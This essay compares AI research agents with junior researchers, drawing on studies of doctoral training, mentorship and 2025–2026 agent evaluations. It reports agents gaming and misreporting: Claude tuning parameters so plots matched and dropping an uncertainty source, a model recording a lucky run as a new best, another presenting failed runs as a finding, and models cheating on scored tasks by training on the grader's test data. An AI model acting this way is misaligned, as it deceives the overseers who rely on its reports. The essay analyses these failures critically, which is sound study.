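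A student can spend four years in a doctoral programme without visible progress in written research skills. Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage in the Skill Development of STEM Graduate Students*, also found evidence that small differences in students' early skill can grow over time. An average learning curve would hide both patterns.

In their second year, the students reported who in the laboratory took part in activities such as discussing ideas, reading the literature, designing experiments and interpreting data. The odds that a student would improve steadily were 4.2 times as high where postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but not yet a permanent post) joined laboratory discussions. Nothing the students reported about their supervisors' activities or mentoring predicted improvement.

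Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this is a smaller effect than "four times as likely". If 20% of students improve steadily in laboratories where postdocs don't join the discussions, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a 51% chance, which is about two and a half times the original 20%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.59 to 11.1, or a chance of 28% to 74% in this example.

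The students were not randomly assigned to laboratories, and laboratories with postdocs who join discussions may differ in other ways, such as having more money or better students. Over half the writing scores were missing by the fourth year. It is also easy to read too much into the result for supervisors. If nearly all supervisors take part in discussions, the survey has hardly any laboratories without a participating supervisor for comparison. A supervisor may also help a student choose a good project without improving the student's writing.

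The psychologist Kevin Dunbar had earlier sat in on the kind of discussion that these students described. For *How scientists think*, he spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, following 19 projects. He recorded laboratory meetings and interviewed scientists before and after them. The recordings were a better source than the interviews or laboratory notebooks, because scientists often could not remember how they had arrived at an idea.

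At a typical meeting, one scientist presented recent results, and the others asked questions and proposed new experiments or different interpretations, which often forced the presenter to rethink the work. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, including a comparison of the Ebola and herpes viruses to explain why Ebola was better for studying a particular question. One discovery happened during a meeting he was taping. A student at these meetings could hear experienced people criticise a half-finished project and change their minds about it.

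The meetings also gave students a realistic idea of how often experiments go wrong. More than half the experiments scientists discussed in Dunbar's recordings had unexpected results, according to Times Higher Education. In one laboratory, whose head had more than 300 publications, Dunbar followed four projects. Two led to discoveries, one failed and one had made no significant progress by the time he stopped collecting data. Neither he nor the scientists had known which projects would lead to discoveries.

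Dunbar chose these laboratories because they were famous and productive, and he had no ordinary ones to compare them with. He also didn't measure whether the students who attended the meetings later chose better projects. His observations suggest how postdocs could help students, but they can't confirm that the discussions caused the improvement Feldon and colleagues found.

Mentors may matter more after the doctorate than during it. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers and concluded that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their trainees' success than doctoral supervisors did.

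To find out whether mentors pass on more than technique, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, traced 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Good mentors attract good students, so their students' success alone is weak evidence of what the mentors passed on. Ma and colleagues therefore compared mentors who were similar in field, publication count, citations and number of students, among other measures, except that one of them later won a scientific prize. They looked at students who had graduated before the prize, when the mentor's public record gave no sign of the difference.

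The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as other mentors' students. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the students and mentors, this fell to about 2.1 times. Both groups had taken first jobs at similarly ranked universities, so employers apparently had not seen one group as more promising.

Successful protégés also tended to work on different topics from their mentors and to write only a small fraction of their papers with them. If mentors had helped mainly by handing over good topics, we would expect the opposite. Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, including how to select problems and frame questions, which students can apply to a new subject.

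They did not measure that knowledge, however. Ambitious students may have noticed, years before a prize committee did, that one of two similar mentors was doing more exciting work. People with good ideas of their own may also be more likely to leave their mentor's topic. And prizes depend on nominations and reputation as well as research quality.

One finding does fit the idea that judgment grows slowly. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the comparison students, before overtaking them. They may have been learning to choose better problems, or they may have worked on good problems from the start that other scientists took a decade to appreciate. Ma and colleagues favour the second explanation.

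### A junior researcher's actual profile

A typical new doctoral student is middling at reading the literature, explaining why a question matters and sketching a plausible experiment. The student is poor at analysing data and presenting results, and often leaves out limitations and other explanations for the findings. Over the next few years, the student improves most at handling data.

Human beginners are weak at execution too, unlike the picture of a capable intern who lacks only direction. Part of a supervisor's job is to check their controls and redo their statistics. Feldon and colleagues point out that written work doesn't reveal skill at the laboratory bench, so the available measurements leave out part of execution. Beginners are probably weak at bench work as well, given how much unwritten detail the builders of the TEA laser needed.

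Of the parts of research judgment, these scores come closest to measuring the ability to tell how much evidence is enough. A researcher who can't think of another explanation for a result will stop collecting evidence too soon. Students' scores start low and hardly improve in four years, so if this skill does come with experience, it takes longer to develop than most internships and many doctorates last.

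Supervisors may misjudge the skills of junior researchers. Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014), in *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, asked students and their mentors about the students' strengths and weaknesses, and in most cases the two named different ones. A scientist who says that an AI system works like a good graduate student may have as unreliable an impression of graduate students as of the system.

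The profile of a junior researcher also depends on who gets hired. An intern at a leading AI company has come through intense competition and may program better than the project's supervisor. Such an intern could fit the usual description well, but mostly because the company selected for execution, not because everyone learns execution first.

### Whether choice of direction improves with seniority

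Most people assume that senior researchers choose better questions. If they do, and better questions lead to more influential papers, a scientist's later papers should have more impact on average than their early ones.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues examined where each scientist's most cited paper falls in the order they published their papers. Counting citations in the first ten years after publication, they found that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the order. For someone who writes 50 papers, it is as likely to be the third as the forty-third. Many scientists publish their most cited paper fairly early in their careers, but the study found that this follows from how many papers they write at different ages.

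To explain the pattern, they modelled the impact *c* of a paper as a product:

c = Q × p

Here each scientist has a *Q* that stays the same throughout a career, while *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone in the field. If two scientists each publish a paper with *p* = 5, the one with *Q* = 4 gets 20 citations and the one with *Q* = 2 gets 10. But the second scientist would get 40 citations from a paper with *p* = 20, so one hit is poor evidence of a high *Q*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *c* = log *Q* + log *p*, and averaging over many papers makes the luck nearly cancel out, which let Sinatra and colleagues estimate *Q* for each person.

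The main sample was 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years, which is enough to detect even a modest improvement with experience. Suppose experience made each paper in the second half of a career twice as likely to be the best one as each paper in the first half. The best paper would then fall in the second half two thirds of the time instead of half. With 2,887 careers, chance moves that share by only about one percentage point, so a difference this large would be obvious.

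"Luck" in this model covers everything that varies between one scientist's papers, including whether the question was a good one. A stable *Q* means that the scientist's contribution to a typical paper's impact, including their choice of direction, does not grow noticeably over a career. It doesn't mean that choosing questions is a matter of luck.

A more direct test of judgment is to ask people to predict an experiment's result. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope did this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the incentive, for example by offering money, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then asked 208 academic experts, as well as doctoral students and non-experts, to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of the arrangements.

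Senior academics did no better than junior ones. Neither academic rank nor citations predicted accuracy, and neither did experience with this kind of experiment. Doctoral students did about as well as the professors. Averaging the experts' forecasts helped far more than picking an eminent one, since the average beat 96% of the individual experts. (AI agents now make similar forecasts about machine-learning experiments.)

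Experts as a group beat non-experts at forecasting how much effort each incentive would produce, but this advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope scored only whether people put the incentives in the right order. Someone deciding which of several ideas to try first mainly needs the right order, so this may be the more discouraging result for choosing a research direction.

These two studies leave open whether judgment improves with experience. DellaVigna and Pope had already decided which incentives were worth testing, and nobody had to propose a better experiment. The experts also made their forecasts only once, so they couldn't learn from the results, and few of them would have studied the task. A senior economist might still be better at seeing that an experiment would be uninteresting whatever the result.

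Citations don't measure other parts of judgment. A researcher who learns to abandon hopeless projects sooner may publish more papers without making the average paper better, which raises productivity in the model but not *Q*. Researchers may also take on harder problems as they improve, as Uri Alon advises, so their success per paper stays the same.

It is also unclear whose judgment a citation count measures. A doctoral student's first papers often answer a question that the supervisor chose, while a professor's later papers often depend on a student's work. If young scientists' papers do as well when they choose their own questions as when their supervisors chose for them, their judgment has presumably improved, even though *Q* stays flat. On the other hand, well-known scientists may attract citations because of their names, which should make their later papers look better than they are,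 yet Sinatra and colleagues found no rise.

Who leaves research also affects comparisons of professors with students, because the professors are those who stayed. If people with poor judgment leave more often, professors should do better than students even if nobody learns anything from experience. DellaVigna and Pope found no such advantage, which makes their result more surprising.

Selection bias can hide improvement in studies of long careers. Scientists whose early papers did well are more likely to get a permanent job, and some of those papers did well by luck. The early records of scientists who stay for 20 years are therefore better than their ability at the time deserved, so their later papers could do no better even if they had improved. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because the scientists who left did not publish the later papers needed to measure it.

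A better test would have the same researchers choose from a set of possible projects early in their careers and again ten years later, when other people had carried out the projects but the researchers had not heard the results. None of the studies described here did that. There is decent evidence that experience teaches people to analyse data, design sound experiments and avoid what will not work in their own field, but not yet that it teaches most of them to pick better questions.

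## Carrying out specified research tasks: speed, success and errors

When someone else sets the goal, research agents now finish much of the work faster than a junior researcher, and sometimes faster than a senior one. Many of their mistakes are ones a beginner would make, but others, such as reporting a check they never ran, are harder for a supervisor to notice.

### A student's project in two weeks

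In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who grades models by year of graduate school, supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, through a real calculation in particle physics. Second-year students in his department usually start with well-defined projects that are sure to work, and choose their own direction later. He picked a second-year project that he was confident he could do himself.

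The project concerned collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of the debris with a single number, the C-parameter, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. The standard approximations give meaningless results at one kink in this distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, and Claude had to correct the prediction there. Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by other companies' models.

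Schwartz first asked each of the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed. He then had three models draft plans and merge them, which produced a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude did the tasks separately and saved a summary of each in a file it could read later. It skipped half the tasks in the first stage until Schwartz noticed. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

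The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later, Claude drew a plot with a convincing uncertainty band around the curve. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

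The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, so everything that followed was wrong. Schwartz also missed this at first and needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and what to derive instead, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations. The mistake resembles those of the undergraduates who sorted mechanics problems by their surface features, although these can mislead experts too.

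Claude also did not know which checks to run on its results, and Schwartz had to name the standard ones. He estimates that a student who didn't know how to do these checks might take two weeks over each, while Claude took about five minutes. But the student would spend most of that time learning the check, and would still know how to do it on the next project.

The final paper took more than 110 drafts, or about eight a day. It contains a new theorem of a kind that Schwartz says is rare, and other physicists are using it. He thinks the project would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone without AI. At two weeks, it was about 26 to 52 times faster than his estimate for working with the student, and 6 to 11 times faster than his estimate for working alone. These ratios rest on one person's guesses, and the speed depended on a supervisor who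 could recognise a wrong answer.

Schwartz says he would have had to check everything in a student's first project too, but a student would "never have handed me a complete draft after three days" and called it perfect.

### Half-day tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures for its whole research organisation. By mid-August 2026, it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

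The 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, so an agent that reruns a broken script all night adds more to it than one that finds a bug in ten minutes. The figure therefore doesn't mean each researcher has the equivalent of three productive interns.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

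Many of these successes were therefore joint work by a person and an agent. The intervention rate doesn't show that agents need more supervision than interns, because OpenAI gives no such rate for interns, who would probably also ask a question or two during a half-day task. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably include many where success is a matter of judgment.

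In troubleshooting experiments, the agents resembled experienced colleagues more than new interns, who usually need help with this. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't running properly. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions.

### Scores in hours of human work

Anthropic has tested its models on a set of automated research tasks and estimated how long a person would need to reach certain scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026, gives these results:

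| Task | Model's result | Reference score | Human time for the reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 399 times faster | 300 times | 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (lower is better) | error of 4.55 | 5.3 | 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | 52 times faster | 4 times | 4–8 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 30.87 | 12 | 4 hours |
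| Writing a compiler | 77% of complex tests | 90% | 40 hours |

The model beat every reference score except the one for the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model lacked research ability.

Anthropic excluded some attempts because the model had cheated to get its score. In the training task, the model moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them.

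Despite these scores, Anthropic judged, after using the model in its daily work, that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

A research problem can be harder than these tasks and still have a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem about how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the share of the "performance gap" that a method recovered:

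PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

For example, suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

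The comparison was not quite even. Assuming eight-hour days, the two people worked about 112 hours in total, while the agents worked 800. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited answers for scoring. Still, the agents cost $22 an hour, which is cheap for research labour, and they achieved a very large improvement.

People also gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described starting direction. Agents without assigned directions converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Nine copies of one model tend to have the same first idea, without the variety that nine interns would bring from their different courses and habits. Agents succeeded with many assigned directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and Wen and colleagues wonder whether agents need good judgment about which directions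 to pursue or only a variety of directions to try.

Not all of the agents' methods worked in new settings. One of the best also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on one of Anthropic's full-size models, the improvement was not statistically significant, possibly because of how they applied it.

The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Each test question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer, see whether its score went up, and work out which was correct. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

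In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the misbehaviour significantly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the set-up. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A monitor had to approve their code before they could train a model, and a separate evaluator kept the test data out of their reach, a precaution supervisors don't normally need with interns.

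### Tasks that are supposed to be easy for an intern

Another way to compare agents with junior researchers is to collect tasks that people find easy. For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks based on their own difficulties with AI agents. The resulting benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks in which an agent acts as a research intern.

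Claude Opus 4.7 with a simple scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent completed 68.3% of the tasks, the most of any of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The worst completed 51.3%. The main results include no scores from human interns, but the design assumes that capable interns can do nearly all the tasks. If so, even the best agent was well behind them. Because the designers looked for tasks that agents tend to get wrong, 68.3% is not an estimate of how much of an intern's job an agent can do.

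The best agent passed 76.9% of the "mindset" tasks, such as disagreeing with instructions or recognising a dead end, but only 57.1% of the "hands-on" tasks, such as coding and processing data. With 82 tasks in all, these percentages correspond to 10 out of 13 and 8 out of 14. Two or three different results would erase the gap, so it is weak evidence against the usual view that agents execute well but have poor judgment.

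In one task, agents had to review a manuscript with fabricated data. Every result ended in the same decimal digit, which Wang and colleagues consider obvious to a human reader. Only Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold noticed, while the other agents wrote about smaller flaws. The same model in another scaffold, Hermes Agent, listed many reasonable criticisms but missed the fabrication. The model could evidently detect the pattern but did not reliably check for it.

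### Models released since September 2026

The models in these studies are already several releases old. Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model has reportedly completed tasks that few graduate students could. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. It also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check.

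METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, the September version, on tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

METR has also piloted a more direct measure of how much a better model helps people with a fixed task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

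Newer models do less well when held to an employer's standard. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the same criteria as for employees, who would have to meet all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

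In November, Epoch tested the next versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard. Epoch's employees are professionals, so a good intern might also fail it.

The kinds of error are changing as well. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he finds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. One of Epoch's October examples may be of this newer kind. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

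### Unchecked claims and lucky measurements

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes three cases from its staff's daily work. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting software to a different type of chip. The model produced a long document with interactive figures, but its central argument was irrelevant because the model had read the source code without checking which method Anthropic's production models used. The user asked twice for fact-checking and still found errors. The model also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

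In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and invented a reason why the existing code avoided it. It then said no with equal confidence, citing outdated documentation from memory. The user told it to run a test, which showed that the interface does accept them and would have settled the question at the start.

In the strangest case, the task was to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with identical code, to try to get a better measurement. It noted a stable median time of 7.58 microseconds but recorded a single run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

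That run was about two standard deviations faster than normal. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single run is that fast about 2.3% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one in 100 runs is

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so the model was almost bound to get its record without improving anything.

Students also say they have checked a calculation when they have only glanced at it, and scientists sometimes repeat an experiment until it works. But someone who had written "same code, lucky measurement" in their notes would usually be too embarrassed to report the result as a record. Anthropic describes a recurring problem of "strange choices beyond what would be seen from a human" researcher or engineer. Its staff picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Anthropic was also comparing against its own professionals, and interns might make some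 strange choices too.

### Why a polished draft is weaker evidence

Supervisors can't redo all of a student's work, so they rely on signs that it is sound. One sign is a clear, complete draft, because a student who has misunderstood a calculation usually has trouble writing it up.

Suppose half of all first drafts contain a serious error, and that students produce a polished draft 80% of the time when the work is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The chance that a polished draft is right is then

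(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An agent might produce a polished draft 95% of the time, whether the work is right or wrong. If half of its drafts are right, a polished one still has a 50% chance of being right, so polish doesn't help the supervisor tell which drafts are right.

By some measures, papers written by agents already look about as good as human ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares them with submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The 39 papers by Claude Code had an average review score of 5.45, and the human submissions averaged 5.42. However, this score barely separates good human papers from bad ones, since those ICLR accepted averaged 5.59 and those it rejected averaged 5.34.

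Other signs that a student's work is reliable fail with Claude for similar reasons. A student who can do a difficult integral can usually be trusted with factors of two, but Claude had trouble with them while running the simulations for Schwartz's paper. Claude also tended to stop checking once it found one error, whereas a student who finds one has probably read the rest as well. Schwartz had to keep telling Claude to check again until it found nothing new.

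He also had models from other companies check Claude's work, and they often caught its mistakes. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms, so their agreement did not prove the work was correct. The supervisor has to inspect the calculation itself or test the result on data the agent has never seen, which takes much longer than reading a draft.

### Which cause fits these errors

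Few of these errors were due to missing information. The model could have tested the interface right away, and did so when the user asked. The reviewing agents had the data containing the suspicious digits.

Inexperience better explains some of what Schwartz saw. Claude did not know which checks physicists normally run, and it borrowed a formula from a system that only looked similar. A second-year student could easily make both mistakes. But a student given clear instructions about honesty will usually follow them. Schwartz told Claude to show each calculation or admit that it didn't know, and found that such measures helped only a little. Anthropic has had several employees working full-time on problems like these for months, and doesn't expect more persistent feedback to solve them in general.

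Training incentives fit the false reports and lucky measurements best. If training rewards a high score or a satisfying answer, a model may learn to produce one even when the work doesn't support it. This would explain the adjusted plots, the record time and Schwartz's observation that under pressure Claude eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want. The cheating on scored tasks is weaker evidence, because many people would also exploit a loophole if only the score counted. None of these studies tested whether changing a model's training made the errors go away.

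Three models from different companies all missed the same terms, which incentives don't easily explain. A model that cannot detect that its answer is wrong may make the same mistake even if its training rewards honesty.

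## Running an open-ended project: when to explore, change course and stop

In an open-ended project, the worker has to decide when to stop, whereas a specified task ends when the score is high enough or the supervisor is satisfied. Before that, the worker has to make several harder decisions: how many ideas to try before settling on one, how strong a test must be before its failure counts against an idea, and whether to repair the work or start again when a reviewer finds a fault. These decisions also depend on how much time and money is left, because a restart that makes sense on the second day may be impossible on the sixth.

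Benchmarks with a fixed score barely test these decisions, because their designers have already made most of them. Some developers have therefore had agents write whole papers and submitted them to conferences, but acceptance is a noisy signal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted.

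Trehan and Chopra (2026) report their failures as well as their success in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They attempted four machine-learning papers with a chain of agents that used 2025 models, and three of the attempts failed. The fourth became a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) doesn't work. It got into a conference for papers with AI first authors, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Anyone who heard only about the acceptance would greatly overestimate the system.

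One of the failed attempts was meant to combine two published methods for planning in a simulated world. Training was slow, and after 1% of the steps the agent switched to a simpler method, without anyone considering whether the project should change course. The agent had treated the long running time as an error to fix, and its fix removed the idea that the experiment was supposed to test. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift".

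### Two questions without published answers

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One team wanted to know whether researchers can break down a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the weights. The other team worked on models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm that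 would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly, and it had to do so without the correct answers for the new data. The alarm also had to depend on a feature specific to this type of model.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model use, separate credits for renting GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments) and web access, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. The agents originally had five days. Both submitted papers that their own AI reviewer rated a "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the organisers gave them a sixth day. People also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice on the research.

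The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. Both graders also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Most of the problems came from what the agents did with those ideas.

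### How the personas project narrowed

The personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploring them. Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues had barred the agent from starting to write in the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a separate AI worker it can call on, judged that the agent had explored enough.

The agent tried the first of its three methods, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two. Its exploration had taken five hours, though an agent reads and programs much faster than a person, so that might cover a week of a student's work. But speed doesn't make up for leaving two methods untested.

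The agent set out to show that training a model towards one trait would also change behaviour the training didn't target. This hypothesis was sensible and important for safety. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim and made the negative result its new finding. It then used far more computing to repeat that result on Qwen models of several sizes and on one Llama model.

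David Africa, who graded the paper, thought that the missing effect, which is hard to produce even under good conditions, was largely due to the small, hand-written or model-generated training texts. If he is right, the agent misdirected its extra computing, since trying more models doesn't fix weak training texts.

The AI reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments requested in the review. One compared changing the model's weights with steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. With the same training budget, changing the weights was no better than steering, which overturned the paper's main claim.

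This would have been a good time to go back to the methods it had skipped. Instead the agent kept what was left of the paper, mostly descriptions of how the traits were arranged, and reported that it had finished. With the extra day it ran one last test, a nine-hour trial of a new method, which failed decisively. By the end it had spent just over a third of its $3,000. Africa wrote in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

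The unspent money is harder to explain than the early commitment. One of the two agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think agents misjudge how much they can do in a given time because they learned from people, who work at a very different speed. An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents did not plan for that.

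Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. The agents had acknowledged their instructions early on but later ignored several of them. On long projects the scaffold has to condense old text to make room in the context, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that instructions were lost this way. If so, some apparent errors of judgment came from missing instructions. A student who forgot the page limit would probably be reminded of it by their supervisor or the next paper they read.

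### What a failed test proves

The TabPFN agent explored more widely. It considered six approaches but had given up on all of them within 14 hours, more than 100 hours before the original deadline. It then argued that no signal from inside the model could do the job, and wrote a paper about that negative result. Ten rounds of AI review and revision followed, each ending in a "Weak Reject". The agent finished with 59% of its budget unspent.

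Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called the argument "a huge leap" from a few failed signals to the conclusion that none exist. He agreed that the signals the agent had tried don't work, because they hadn't worked in his own experience either. So the agent may have been right to drop each idea but wrong to conclude that no working signal exists.

The agents in both projects also relied on tests that were too small or too artificial to settle much. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working. A weak test would detect a working idea only 30% of the time, and it wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. If the idea fails the test, the chance that it works after all is

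(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24

The failed test lowers the chance that the idea works only from 30% to 24%, which is little reason to give up on a good idea. If the test detected working ideas 90% of the time, the same failure would lower the chance to about 4%.

Weak tests do more damage when the best idea is tested first. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it on weak evidence and moved on to the next, so they ended up with their weakest hypothesis. A more patient researcher would give the largest test to the idea that would be most valuable if it worked.

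Experts make this mistake too. The methodologists and statisticians whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned in 1969 chose badly when they picked sample sizes by intuition. The agent could have calculated the right sample size in seconds and had the money to pay for it, but it first had to realise that the calculation was needed.

The alarm that the TabPFN agent finally recommended used only the model's predictions, not its inner workings. It beat two published methods on datasets with artificial changes. On a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on these datasets but only 0.60 on data that had changed naturally. Nguyen also thought it was essentially an existing method.

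### Noticing a fault and weighing it

Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also found many of the faults that the original authors later found:

| Project | Original author's objection | Comment from the agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
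| Personas | Scoring a trait by its typical vocabulary may be circular | A fixed word list may pick up the topic instead of the trait |
| Personas | Heavy hedging hides what the agent did | A 40-line passage "argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six failed statistics don't rule out an advantage |
| TabPFN | The recommended method is not new | The method is off-the-shelf |

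The original authors treated some of these faults as fatal. The AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. When a review attacked the basis of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could call the paper honest. A caveat is a good response to a small fault, but if the training data can't answer the question, admitting this in the paper still leaves the question unanswered.

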